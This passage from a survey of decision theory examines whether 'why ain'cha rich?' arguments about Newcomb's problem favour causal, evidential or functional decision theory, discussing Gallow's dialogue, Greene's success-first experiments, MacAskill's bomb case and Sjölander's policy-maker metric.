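Wells considers a related excuse, that the follower of EDT loses money only because she can't bind herself in advance to take the box for free. He replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, and that something both groups lack can't explain why one of them does worse. That doesn't quite follow, because the same lack can hurt one group more than the other. If two sailors both lack life jackets, the one who can't swim will do worse for want of one. Still, the follower of EDT needs to bind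 herself only because she will follow EDT later, so the excuse does little to defend the theory.

### Whose long run?

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, tries to state the demand for equal opportunities exactly. The paper is a dialogue between Erica, who follows EDT, and Chloe, a causal decision theorist who keeps revising her proposal as Erica finds problems with it. They imagine facing the same choice many times, so that luck evens out. Chloe wants to compare people who face each possible situation equally often, but in Newcomb's problem the frequency of full boxes depends on how the person chooses. She therefore needs a formula that separates the option from the long run in which she evaluates it:

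R(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × U(A and K)

This is the average return of option A in the long run that someone who takes option B should expect. Each K is again a hypothesis about how the outcome depends causally on the act. P(K | B) is how often that hypothesis is true for people who take B, and U(A and K) is what A pays when it is. With a 99% accurate predictor, Newcomb's problem gives these averages:

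| | In a one-boxer's long run | In a two-boxer's long run |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Two-boxing | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Erica compares what each person makes in her own long run, while Chloe compares the two figures in a single column. Chloe proposes that an option is irrational if the person who took it would have made more in her long run by taking the alternative. By this test one-boxing is irrational, because the one-boxer would have made $1,000 more in her long run by two-boxing, while two-boxing passes the test.

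Erica tests this proposal on a game with a black door and a white door. If the predictor predicts that the player will open the black door, there is $100 behind the white one, and if he predicts white, there is $100 behind the black one. He is right 80% of the time. Someone who always opens the black door finds the money 20% of the time and averages $20. Opening the white door in those same games would have averaged $80, so Chloe's proposal rules out the black door. By symmetry it also rules out the white door. Some causal decision theorists accept that a problem like this has no rational choice, but Chloe would rather not accept that.

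She tries evaluating strategies instead of single acts, where a strategy sets the probability of opening each door. A strategy is irrational if another would have made more money over the same long run. If Chloe opens each door half the time, the money will be behind each door half the time, and it looks as if every strategy would average $50. Every strategy other than this even split fails the test. The even split is also an equilibrium, because once Chloe expects to follow it, neither door looks better.

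But the predictor foresees which door Chloe will open each time, not just how often she opens it. When the money is behind the black door, she opens it only 20% of the time, so the even split really averages $20. Someone who opened the black door every time in the same long run would average $50, but then the predictor would be right about her only half the time. The predictor's accuracy and the share of rounds with money behind the black door together determine how often a player opens each door. Nobody can follow a different strategy in Chloe's long run and still be as predictable as Chloe, so comparing the two strategies means comparing a predictable person with an unpredictable one.

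Chloe then proposes to treat everyone as unpredictable. She ignores the correlation between the door she opens and where the money is, so the even split scores $50 again. In choices between two options, the strategies that succeed by this standard are exactly those that deliberational causal decision theory recommends. On that theory, associated with Brian Skyrms and James Joyce, the agent keeps revising her probabilities for her own acts until she reaches an equilibrium.

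Erica answers with a two-envelope game. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expects the player to take Y, and nothing if he expects her to take X. He is right 90% of the time. Let *x* be the probability that Chloe takes X. The chance that X contains the $100 is then 0.1*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*). In equilibrium the envelopes are equally attractive, so this chance must be 20%, since 20% of $100 is $20. Solving for *x* gives 7/8.

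If Chloe were unpredictable, every strategy would average $20 in this long run, so taking X seven times out of eight passes her test. But she is predictable. When she takes X she averages $10, and when she takes Y she gets $20:

7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25

Erica takes Y every time, gets $20 every time, and asks Chloe why she isn't rich. Chloe would like to reply that she did as well as anyone could have in her own long run, but she could have taken Y and made $20 every time. She could truthfully have replied that she did as well as anyone could have if the predictor had been useless. Erica points out that Chloe knows he isn't, and Chloe drops the proposal.

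### Wealth created and wealth held

Chloe now gives up looking for one long run in which to compare everybody. She lets each person be judged in her own long run, as Erica does, but she changes what counts as doing well. Money that the world hands to people regardless of their choices should not count in their favour. An heir can be rich without being a wise investor, and to judge her investments, we ask what her fortune would have been if she had invested differently. Chloe defines the loss from an option as

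L(A) = R(not-A | A) − R(A | A)

The loss from option A is what people who take A would have made in the long run from the alternative, minus what they make from A. A negative loss means that they make more from A than they would have from the alternative. An option is irrational if its loss is greater than the alternative's.

| Choice | Average winnings | What the alternative would have averaged | Loss |
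|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, one box | $990,000 | $991,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb, both boxes | $11,000 | $10,000 | −$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

This proposal handles the doors well. Both choices lose $60, so the loss is unavoidable and either door is permissible. One-boxers' loss of $1,000 is avoidable. In the envelope game, however, Chloe must now always take X. She averages $10, half of what Erica makes and less than the $11.25 from her previous strategy.

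Chloe accepts this. She thinks rational people can foreseeably end up poor, and she judges rationality by the wealth a choice creates rather than the wealth the chooser ends up with. She asks Erica, "If you're so smart, why'd you lose so much money?" Erica has on average $90 available in envelope X and leaves it there, so she squanders $70 a round. Chloe never has more than $20 available on average, and squanders only $10.

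The envelope game makes this criterion hard to accept as a measure of success. It counts $90 against Erica, but people who take X hardly ever find that money. The $90 is there on average only because the predictor expects Erica to leave it. Nobody could make $90 a round against this predictor with a policy of taking X, even though a causal decision theorist would be right to say that, in the causal sense, Erica would have got the money by taking X.

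Erica's own reply is that in Newcomb's problem she gave up the thousand to get the million. Chloe gives Lewis's answer that the money was already there, and adds that playing repeatedly changes nothing. One choice has no effect on the next prediction, so the predictor could have made all his predictions before the first round. Neither persuades the other. Erica grants that she didn't cause the million to be there, but maintains that leaving the thousand behind is evidence that the million is there, and that this is enough for her to take credit for it.

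### Opportunities, causes and evidence

Erica also suggests a simpler way to measure what a choice earns, by how much the person's fortune changes when she makes it. By that measure, one-boxing earns $1 million. Chloe replies with a version in which the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account the day before, and the player decides only whether to take the visible $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 doesn't change the player's fortune, although Erica agrees that this version is the same as the original in every relevant respect. To treat the two versions alike, Chloe compares what a person has with what she would have had if she had chosen differently, holding the prediction fixed. "Created" therefore relies on the same causal counterfactual that CDT uses to evaluate acts.

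The term "opportunity" relies on it too. Wells counts two people as having equal opportunities if they face the same circumstances equally often. He defines a circumstance as one of Lewis's hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's acts. Ahmed has argued for a different definition, which Jack Spencer explains in a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, a 2018 collection of essays that Ahmed edited. A person has a causal opportunity to get a prize if she gets it because of what she does, or if she would have had a real chance of getting it had she acted differently. She has an evidential opportunity to get it if her confidence that she will get it depends on what she currently intends to do.

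Comparing only people who had the same opportunities in Newcomb's problem favours neither causal nor evidential decision theory until someone says what an opportunity is. Among people with the same causal opportunities, two-boxers are always $1,000 richer. If we group people by their evidential opportunities instead, everyone belongs in one group, because each person's confidence about the million depends on what she intends, and one-boxers are richer on average.

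Spencer objects that we could improve people's evidential opportunities just by deluding them. Convincing poor people that hard work will make them rich doesn't give them a chance to become rich. This is a good objection to a definition based on confidence alone. It has less force if, as Greene stipulates, the agent's probabilities match the objective chances, because her confidence then isn't a delusion.

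In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues that two-boxers can't rely even on the ordinary notion of opportunity. The argument starts with a voter called Jones, who has a chip in his brain. The chip detects a pattern that always appears a few seconds before Jones decides to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, a neurosurgeon called Black will make Jones vote for Obama. Jones chooses Obama on his own, so Black does nothing. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, because Black would have prevented it.

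Suppose that Jones is choosing between two buttons. Button O pays $1,000, and button M pays nothing by itself. If the chip detects the pattern that always precedes a decision to press M, Black reprograms the machine so that either button also pays $1,000,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. Black can prevent Jones from pressing M without getting the million, so by the earlier reasoning Jones has no opportunity to press M without getting it. But Black never interferes with Jones's finger, so Jones does have an opportunity to press M. It seems to follow that he has an opportunity to press M and get the million. If he presses O and gets only $1,000, he can't complain that he had no opportunity to get more.

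A two-boxer can object to the first step by saying that if Jones had pressed M without the pattern having appeared, he would have got nothing, so he could have missed the million after all. But then she should say something similar about the voter and give up the usual description of that case.

Comparing players who had equal causal opportunities doesn't always favour CDT, either. Spencer describes a game in which the player takes either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes. A reliable predictor has put $100 in one of the boxes. If he expected the player to take a box, he put the money in the other one. If he expected her to take the envelope, he tossed a coin to decide which box to put the money in. Someone who thinks the boxes equally likely to hold the money values each of them at $50, so CDT tells her to take a box. People who take a box almost always get nothing, while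 people who take the envelope always get $40. Everyone could have got $100 by choosing the right box, so Spencer thinks all the players have equal opportunities in both the causal and the evidential sense.

Wells's stricter definition gives the two-boxer's side a reply, because it counts where the money is as well as which prizes are available. People who take box A nearly always face a game with the money in B, whereas people who take the envelope face that game only half the time. Their circumstances therefore differ, and comparing their winnings proves nothing. But the same definition would also disqualify the observation that people who take a box do badly against this predictor, and many people think a player should attend to exactly that.

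Evidential decision theorists have their own equal-opportunity rule, which Erica uses to reject comparisons with people who got rich from transparent boxes. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, concludes that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument ends in deadlock.

### What the two-boxer is trying to achieve

Noonan (2015), in *Two-boxing is irrational*, argues that two-boxers can't state a sensible aim. Someone who has decided to take both boxes but hasn't yet done so can't say that she is doing what will get her the most money, because she believes that she will get a million if she takes one box and a thousand if she takes both. Her aim can't be just to get something, since she also expects to get something if she takes one box. The only aim left is to get more than she would get if she were to take one box.

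Noonan thinks such aims are sometimes intelligible. A businessman might want to do better in every deal than his rival would have done in his place. Suppose he can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes his rival would have made $1 million. His aim then gives him the ordinary aim of making more than $1 million. This rules out the easy option but gives him no reason to prefer one of the remaining two over the other. Noonan's principle is that an aim involving what would have happened can justify an act only by combining with the agent's beliefs to produce an aim she can state without mentioning what would have happened.

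The two-boxer fails this test. She believes that the opaque box is empty and that she would get nothing if she were to take it alone, so her aim of getting more than that is just the aim of getting more than nothing. But she also believes that if she does take one box, she will get a million, which is more than nothing. The one-boxer doesn't have this problem, because she can say that she is trying to get a million.

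Noonan allows that an ordinary aim, wanting a day of leisure, justifies the farmer in a story of Hume's who refuses to help his neighbour with the harvest. The two-boxer's wish to have the $1,000 she can see is different, because in Newcomb's problem the agent cares only about her total. She wants the visible $1,000 for what it adds to that total, and it adds something only in comparison with what she would have had without it.

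Noonan's argument is a fair description of how the two sides differ, and it explains why a one-boxer needn't care about Chloe's criterion, since her "wealth created" measures the aim Noonan considers suspect. But as an argument against two-boxing, it depends entirely on the principle about aims, which Noonan acknowledges two-boxers must reject. They have a reason to reject it, because they think the point of choosing is to make a difference, and one can't say what difference an act makes without saying what would have happened otherwise.

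## Judging whole decision theories instead of single acts

Wells and Gallow score single choices, but Greene thinks we should score the decision theories that lead people to make them, much as pharmacologists test drugs. Pharmacologists give a drug to patients, control for anything else that might affect them and see how they do, rather than trying to deduce from first principles which drug ought to work. Greene calls a decision theory "success-first" if it is justified by results of this kind.

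Greene's experiments are thought experiments, since the description of a decision problem usually contains everything one needs to work out the results. Each has three steps:

1. Describe how the agent sees her situation, including her probabilities and her beliefs about what causes what.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that mistakes can't affect the result.
3. Vary one factor, and work out how well people do on average for each value of it.

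The second step seems reasonable, since we don't blame a flu treatment for not helping patients who mistakenly think they have flu. Greene also assumes that everyone has unlimited capacity to think. The third step doesn't specify which factor to vary, and in Newcomb's problem the choice of factor determines who wins.

Suppose an experiment varies the agent's act. It starts when the agent can act, and by then the opaque box is already full or empty. A careful experimenter holds fixed whatever the act can't affect, so she compares one-boxers and two-boxers whose boxes have the same contents, and finds that the two-boxers get $1,000 more.

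If we vary the decision theory instead of the act, the experiment starts when the agent could first have adopted the theory, which is normally before the prediction. The prediction is then one of the theory's effects, so holding it fixed would be like testing a fever drug while holding the patients' temperatures fixed. Theories that recommend one-boxing therefore earn more, averaging $990,000 against $11,000 for theories that recommend two-boxing.

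Both experiments measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks that someone with the general outlook of a causal decision theorist can still endorse one-boxing. For evidential decision theorists, Greene describes a less standard experiment. It varies the act but holds fixed only those things about which the act provides no evidence, so the contents of a closed box can vary with the choice. The experiments favour these choices:

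| What the experiment varies | Closed box | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, holding fixed what it doesn't cause | Take both | Take both | Smoke |
| The act, holding fixed what it gives no evidence about | Take one | Take both | Abstain, on the standard version of EDT |
| The decision theory, holding fixed what it doesn't cause | Take one | Leave the $1,000 | Smoke |

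Greene prefers to vary the theory because it would be odd if being rational held people back. If people have the same goals, and we remove all differences in ability, belief and luck, the ones who tend to do best should be the most rational. The idea is attractive, but a two-boxer can say that finding the box empty is bad luck, which Greene hasn't removed.

In the smoking lesion, Greene assumes that Susan's decision theory has no effect on whether she gets the lesion, since otherwise the case would be another Newcomb problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion causes cancer in 99% of the people who have it, and 1% of other people get cancer. If half the followers of every theory have the lesion, half of them get cancer whatever they do. Those whose theory recommends smoking then average $501,000, compared with $500,000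 for those whose theory recommends abstaining.

EDT's loss here is open to doubt. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, if everyone around Susan followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. So if she is right about the correlation, she must live among people who follow some other theory and not know that she differs from them. Greene's second step was supposed to remove that kind of ignorance. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

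Greene's rule about when the experiment starts also has the odd consequence that the test's result can depend on when the predictor studied the agent. The agent's theory could have affected the prediction if the predictor studied her last week, but not if the predictor finished before she was born. In the second case, Greene says, we would be testing whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. Her theory could then affect only whether she takes the visible $1,000. FDT recommends one-boxing in both cases, as long as the prediction depends on her decision function, so it can recommend one-boxing where Greene's test favors two-boxing.

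### Which contests are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares also judge theories by results. They measure how much utility agents would get on average if they faced a problem repeatedly, and they claim that FDT does better than both its rivals. They imagine an agent who faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion. If half of all agents have the lesion, the averages are these:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total |
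|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | $990,000 | $501,000 | $1,491,000 |
| EDT | $990,000 | $500,000 | $1,490,000 |
| CDT | $11,000 | $501,000 | $512,000 |

FDT's lead over EDT is only $1,000, and it comes from a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares want to abandon. Their blackmail case is better evidence. A blackmailer has a computer program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she starts the program and sends a blackmail letter only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once the letter arrives, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, so their followers get the letter and lose $1,000. FDT recommends refusing, so its followers rarely get the letter. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusers lose $900 on average. If she did so more than 0.1% of the time, refusing would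 cost more than $1,000 on average and FDT would recommend paying.

A predictor can make any theory win by paying only its followers, as with the alphabetical rule. Such a win doesn't count in the theory's favor, just as patients' deaths don't count against a drug if someone poisons everyone who takes it. Greene excludes these cases by requiring problems to be "theory-extensional", meaning that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory.

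Newcomb's problem meets this requirement because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing whatever theory the agent follows. Even if she made her prediction by scanning the agent's brain and finding that he follows CDT, the problem would still be acceptable as long as she would have filled the box for a CDT follower who was going to take one box by mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". This is stricter than Greene's condition. Suppose a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Greene's condition seems to allow this case, because the prize depends on behaviour and not on a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude it because the behaviour belongs to a different dilemma. FDT's followers would lose in this case, so Yudkowsky and Soares need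 to exclude it if they are to find what they hope for, a theory that matches or beats its rivals in every fair problem. Greene suspects that no theory is best in every acceptable experiment, and so has less need of a strict condition.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a gap in even the stricter condition. Suppose a game punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT. The game responds only to what people do, yet Fiona always loses, while followers of CDT and EDT might win. A fairer game would make each player compete against a copy of herself, but they don't know how to make such adjustments in a principled and general way.

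In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that grew out of his refereeing the FDT paper for a journal, Schwarz argues that "depends" is ambiguous. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it concerns what would happen if the agent acted differently, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks this reading is tailored to FDT.

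The conditions do seem to favour theories that choose policies, because both allow payoffs to depend on what an agent would do in situations that never arise. With transparent boxes, someone who finds an empty box is poor because of what she would have done with a full one. If we allow such payoffs and take the average from before the prediction, average winnings depend only on the agent's policy and on chance. An updateless agent with accurate beliefs picks the policy with the highest average, so no other theory can do better on this measure. Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, says that it is optimal in this sense in any one-player game that can be laid out as a tree of choices and chance events. He is right, but this is another case of a theory being optimal by its own standard.

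A condition that banned payoffs based on predictions of what an agent would do would rule out the transparent-box and blackmail cases, where policy-choosing theories most clearly do better than EDT. The ban would also be arbitrary, because lenders and employers, as well as blackmailers, respond to what they think people would do. A causal decision theorist doesn't need it anyway. She can accept that these cases show which dispositions lead to better outcomes and still deny that they show which acts are rational.

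### From good dispositions to rational acts

FDT's inventors move from binding oneself in advance to acting as though already bound. Schwarz later describes how this idea generalizes to the view that people should deliberately choose whatever acts successful people are disposed to perform, even if they never expected to meet a predictor. FDT is one of several theories that result from this view.

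Schwarz rejects this inference from dispositions to acts. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in a similar situation again. If the blackmailer is reliable enough, FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz asks, "How is that even relevant?" The victim has already received the threat and can't choose not to have received it.

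According to Schwarz, whether FDT's followers do better depends on how one measures success. Among people who have already received a threat, or who are already looking into transparent boxes, CDT's followers do better. Over a whole life, FDT's followers may do better, because they receive fewer threats. An engineer trying to build a successful agent should take this into account, but Schwarz doesn't think it makes refusing to pay the $1 rational.

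It's also unclear that the engineer should choose FDT. Schwarz would build an agent who follows CDT but cares what happens to other people. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride would refuse to submit to blackmail, because it would rather be ruined. These agents would still two-box, but Schwarz says Newcomb problems practically never arise in a world like ours. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the success of stubborn or cooperative people supports FDT. It doesn't answer Greene, who compares theories among people with the same goals, because adding pride or concern for others changes an agent's goals.

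Schwarz also describes a case where FDT seems to give the engineer bad advice. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, although he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. But his disposition had no effect on his father's choice. An engineer who cared only about this man would build him to follow CDT, because he would then have a much better life. A defender of FDT could reply that families who follow CDT would tend to die out, but that changes the question from how well one agent does to how well a whole line of agents does.

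When a reader objected that FDT's followers do better on average, Schwarz suggested a different test. It compares how well agents' choices turn out across many kinds of decision problem, ignoring how the agents came to face them. On that test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT. Schwarz added that he couldn't prove his test was better.

### The bomb in the left box

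MacAskill's case against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* begins with an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to see which box she would take. If the predictor expected the agent to take the right box, she put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise she put nothing in it. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

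CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the bomb, because if the agent's decision function returned "left", it would almost certainly have returned "left" in the simulation too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects that this recommendation violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the very basic principle that an agent who is certain what each option would bring should choose the best one.

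Suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing $1 billion. The expected costs of the two choices depend on when we calculate them:

| Time of the calculation | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction (ex ante) | Less than a trillionth of a cent | About $100 |
| After she sees the bomb (ex post) | $1 billion | $100 |

Judged before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box is better unless death by burning is worse for the agent than losing $100 trillion trillion. Demski defends the left box on this basis, arguing that it is optimal given the probabilities that define the problem. He compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and now says that betting was irrational.

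The comparison with the gambler is a fair defence of the policy. But the gambler can't take back her bet, while the agent can still pay $100 and live. A defender of FDT has to say that the agent should treat the policy as binding even though she is free to abandon it.

MacAskill also objects to judging choices by earlier probabilities in general. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and found she prefers hummus. Her earlier probabilities favor avocado, yet she should obviously have hummus. Demski replies that updateless decision theory compares policies, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "choose avocado" even by the earlier probabilities. This answers the objection, because judging policies by the earlier probabilities gives the same advice as using the new information in ordinary cases. The advice can differ when, as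 in Bomb, somebody has already responded to how the agent would use that information.

Another commenter points out that the description of Bomb doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when there is a bomb. The predictor will then almost always leave the left box empty, and the agent will pay $100 only in the rare cases when the predictor errs. Even an updateless agent who sees a bomb should therefore take the right box. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

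In that version, an agent who sees a bomb can't be sure she isn't the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she may reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is the simulation, because the simulation will end anyway, and that taking the left box will kill her if she is real. The commenter thinks updateless decision theory can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another reader replied that even a selfish person would have wanted, before opening her eyes, to commit to the left box. But the agent made no such commitment, and both readers eventually agreed that taking the right box would be rational for her.

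Demski and MacAskill also disagree about what a decision problem is. Demski thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they handle that whole process. If MacAskill had described only a visible bomb and a $100 fee, FDT would recommend paying, since nothing else would depend on the agent's decision function. For CDT and EDT, the problem would be unchanged. Schwarz's test favors CDT and EDT because it ignores how problems came about.

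Some people prefer to judge acts and procedures separately. On MacAskill's distinction between the two, the best kind of person to be may sometimes perform the wrong act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* treats the case for taking the left box as something like a reason to cooperate with one's past self, which need not be part of decision theory. *Coherent Care*, an essay on LessWrong, rejects the idea that updateless theories and their rivals merely answer different questions, one about policies and the other about acts.

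### When to start counting

The Bomb case shows that a decision theory's average success is undefined until we choose a time from which to measure it. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes standard decision theory as requiring agents to privilege the time of decision. It is reasonable to ask why that time is special, but those who reject it don't agree on a replacement.

Greene counts a theory's effects from the time the agent could first adopt it. If the predictor in Bomb died before the agent was born, the agent's theory had no effect on the simulation, so by Greene's causal test the agent should presumably pay $100 to take the right box. FDT recommends the left box however long ago the predictor died.

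Greene discusses three older proposals that start from other times. David Gauthier holds that people should carry out a plan if adopting it was best at some earlier time, but he doesn't say which time. In Newcomb's problem, this means one-boxing if that time came before the prediction and two-boxing if it came after. Edward McClennen starts from the moment the agent actually made a resolution, so someone who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes should take both. Christopher Meacham says agents should follow the strategy they would have chosen by their initial credences, before they had any evidence.

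Meacham's starting point is the least arbitrary of the three, but it is hard to use. Suppose the predictor acts at noon on a certain day. A causal decision theorist with no evidence must ask how likely she is to be located before that time, because otherwise a strategy of one-boxing could not cause the box to be full. If the predictor is nearly perfect, one-boxing is the better strategy when this probability is above 0.001, and two-boxing is better when it is below. Greene doubts that anyone could say what the probability should be.

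Decision theories can also be judged from outside the agent's life. Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could promote one theory across a population. Yudkowsky and Soares take a parent's, and suggest that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on what the parent knows. If the predictor is long dead and the parent can't see into the opaque box, he should hope that his daughter is a one-boxer. If he has looked inside and she hasn't, he should hope that she takes both boxes, because she will then get $1,000 more whatever he saw. Looking inside the box can therefore change which theory he hopes she follows, even though he wants the same thing for her in both cases.

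## Why scoring a decision theory already requires one

To say that a follower of CDT would do better with EDT, one has to imagine her following EDT and decide what else would then be different, including whether her opaque box would still be empty. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theory researcher, argues in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that the two sides can't agree about this because they disagree about how to interpret such counterfactuals. The choice of metric therefore determines which theory scores better.

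Greene models the testing of decision theories on drug trials, which also depend on what would happen if a patient took the drug. This "if" causes no trouble in drug trials because researchers assign the drug at random. The treated patients then don't differ systematically from the others, so their outcomes are a good guide to how the others would have done with the drug. An evidential and a causal decision theorist could therefore agree on the trial's result even though they interpret the "if" differently.

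People who follow different decision theories do differ systematically when they face Newcomb's predictor, because they tend to find different things in the box. Let D be the theory a person follows and U her winnings. There are then two obvious ways to score a theory d:

- Conditioning gives E(U | D = d), the average winnings of the people who follow d.
- Intervening gives E(U(d)), the average winnings if somebody made people follow d, which would change whatever their theory causes and leave everything else as it was.

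Counting everyone's money does not avoid the choice, because it amounts to conditioning on the theory each person follows. What a theory's followers earn is a reason to adopt it only if a new follower can expect to face the same circumstances they did.

### What is different and what stays the same

*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, an essay on LessWrong, calls what separates the theories a "supposition rule". The rule specifies what one imagines to be different when considering an option, what one holds fixed, and what may change along with the option. Two people can agree completely about what causes what and how often everything happens, and still use different supposition rules. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, followers of EDT and CDT disagree only about whether someone who imagines smoking should also imagine being more likely to have the lesion.

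There are more than two such rules. FDT has the agent imagine that her decision function returns something else, which is mathematically false if it actually returns "two-box". Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why she shouldn't instead imagine being the kind of agent who one-boxes. Such agents could exist, so she wouldn't be imagining anything impossible. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a forum post, points out that a physical agent will do whatever its software and the laws of physics make it do. Any comparison of decision theories therefore relies on a counterfactual, and the result depends heavily on which counterfactual one uses.

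It goes a little too far to say, as a stronger version of Oesterheld's argument does, that each theory stipulates what expected value is and so the theories share no quantity that one could deliver more of. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* explains that Joyce showed EDT and CDT use the same formula for expected utility with different supposition rules. Both sides also value outcomes in the same way. If Irene leaves with a million and Rachel with a thousand, everyone agrees that Irene got more. But they have no agreed way of saying what Rachel would have got if she had been an evidential decision theorist.

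The stronger version works better against claims that FDT outperforms CDT, because the two sides may disagree about who is choosing. Suppose an agent plays a game against an exact copy of herself in another room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. FDT recommends cooperating because it treats the two players as running one procedure, which settles both choices. CDT recommends defecting because the agent can't affect what happens in the other room. Pairs who follow FDT get $1,000,000 each and pairs who follow CDT get $1,000 each, but that comparison treats the copy's choice as part of what the agent chooses.

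Good results can't by themselves justify such a view of agency. A "genetic decision theory", for example, might count anyone with the same genes as the same agent. Identical twins who both followed it would cooperate in this game and get a million each, but nobody would conclude from this that people should identify themselves with their genes.

Testing predictions can count against the genetic theory, but it doesn't help to decide between FDT and CDT. Real twins often choose differently, so a follower of the genetic theory will sometimes cooperate while her twin defects, contrary to what her view of agency predicts. A follower of CDT who faces an exact copy expects it to do whatever she does, just as a follower of FDT would. She defects anyway because she doesn't think the copy's choice is hers to make.

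### A policy-maker's score

Sjölander's recent *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* proposes a metric for how well a decision theory performs. Sjölander complains that philosophers call one theory better than another without defining good performance, and that such claims risk being mere opinions. He rejects two natural candidates, the average winnings of people who perform an act and the average winnings if everyone were made to perform it, because they score acts rather than theories. He proposes E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if a policy-maker set everybody's decision theory to d through education or regulation.

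He then proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this metric, given two assumptions:

1. The beliefs that people use to apply their theory are correct. Followers of EDT know the average utility of people who perform each act, and followers of CDT know what the average would be if everyone performed it.
2. A person's theory affects her utility only through the act it leads her to perform. This would be false if, for instance, following CDT made people miserably introspective.

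Under the first assumption, everyone who follows a given theory, EDT or CDT, performs the same act, because the theory's advice depends on averages that are the same for everyone. Under the second, a theory whose followers all perform act a scores E(U(a)), the average if everyone were made to perform a. CDT by definition picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), so no theory that gives everyone the same advice can score higher.

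The metric thus applies CDT's own supposition rule to theories instead of acts, so CDT's win isn't surprising. We can prove a parallel theorem for EDT by conditioning instead of intervening. To do this, we replace the second assumption with the assumption that once we know someone's act, we learn nothing more about her winnings from her theory. The score of a theory whose followers all perform a is then E(U | A = a), the average winnings of people who perform a. EDT by definition picks the act with the highest average, so it now does at least as well as CDT.

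CDT scores lower on Sjölander's metric than the "personal decision theory" he introduces, on which each person does what would be best for her rather than what would be best on average in the population. Suppose that smoking would make 60% of people happy and the other 40% unhappy, that not smoking would do the reverse, and that happiness counts as 1 and unhappiness as 0. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke and the average would be 0.6. If everyone followed the personal theory with correct beliefs, only the first group would smoke and the average would be 1. But followers of the personal theory know much more in this comparison, since each of them must know exactly how smoking would affect her. A causal decision theorist who knew that much about herself would presumably act on that knowledge too.

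### The metric in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem the second assumption can fail, because a person's theory may affect the prediction. Sjölander mentions eye movements, body language and neural activity as things a predictor could observe and a decision theory could influence. Call the visible prize x and the hidden prize z. Followers of CDT take both boxes, and followers of EDT take one if the predictor is accurate enough, so the scores are

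CDT: x + z × (1 − the chance of a two-boxing prediction if everyone followed CDT)

EDT: z × (1 − the chance of a two-boxing prediction if everyone followed EDT)

Let Δ be the first of these chances minus the second, that is, how much giving people CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects them to two-box. CDT then leads by x − zΔ, so it wins exactly when Δ is less than x/z. With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. (The personal theory recommends two-boxing as well and gets the same score as CDT. A misprint just before the equation that establishes this has EDT where Sjölander means the personal theory.)

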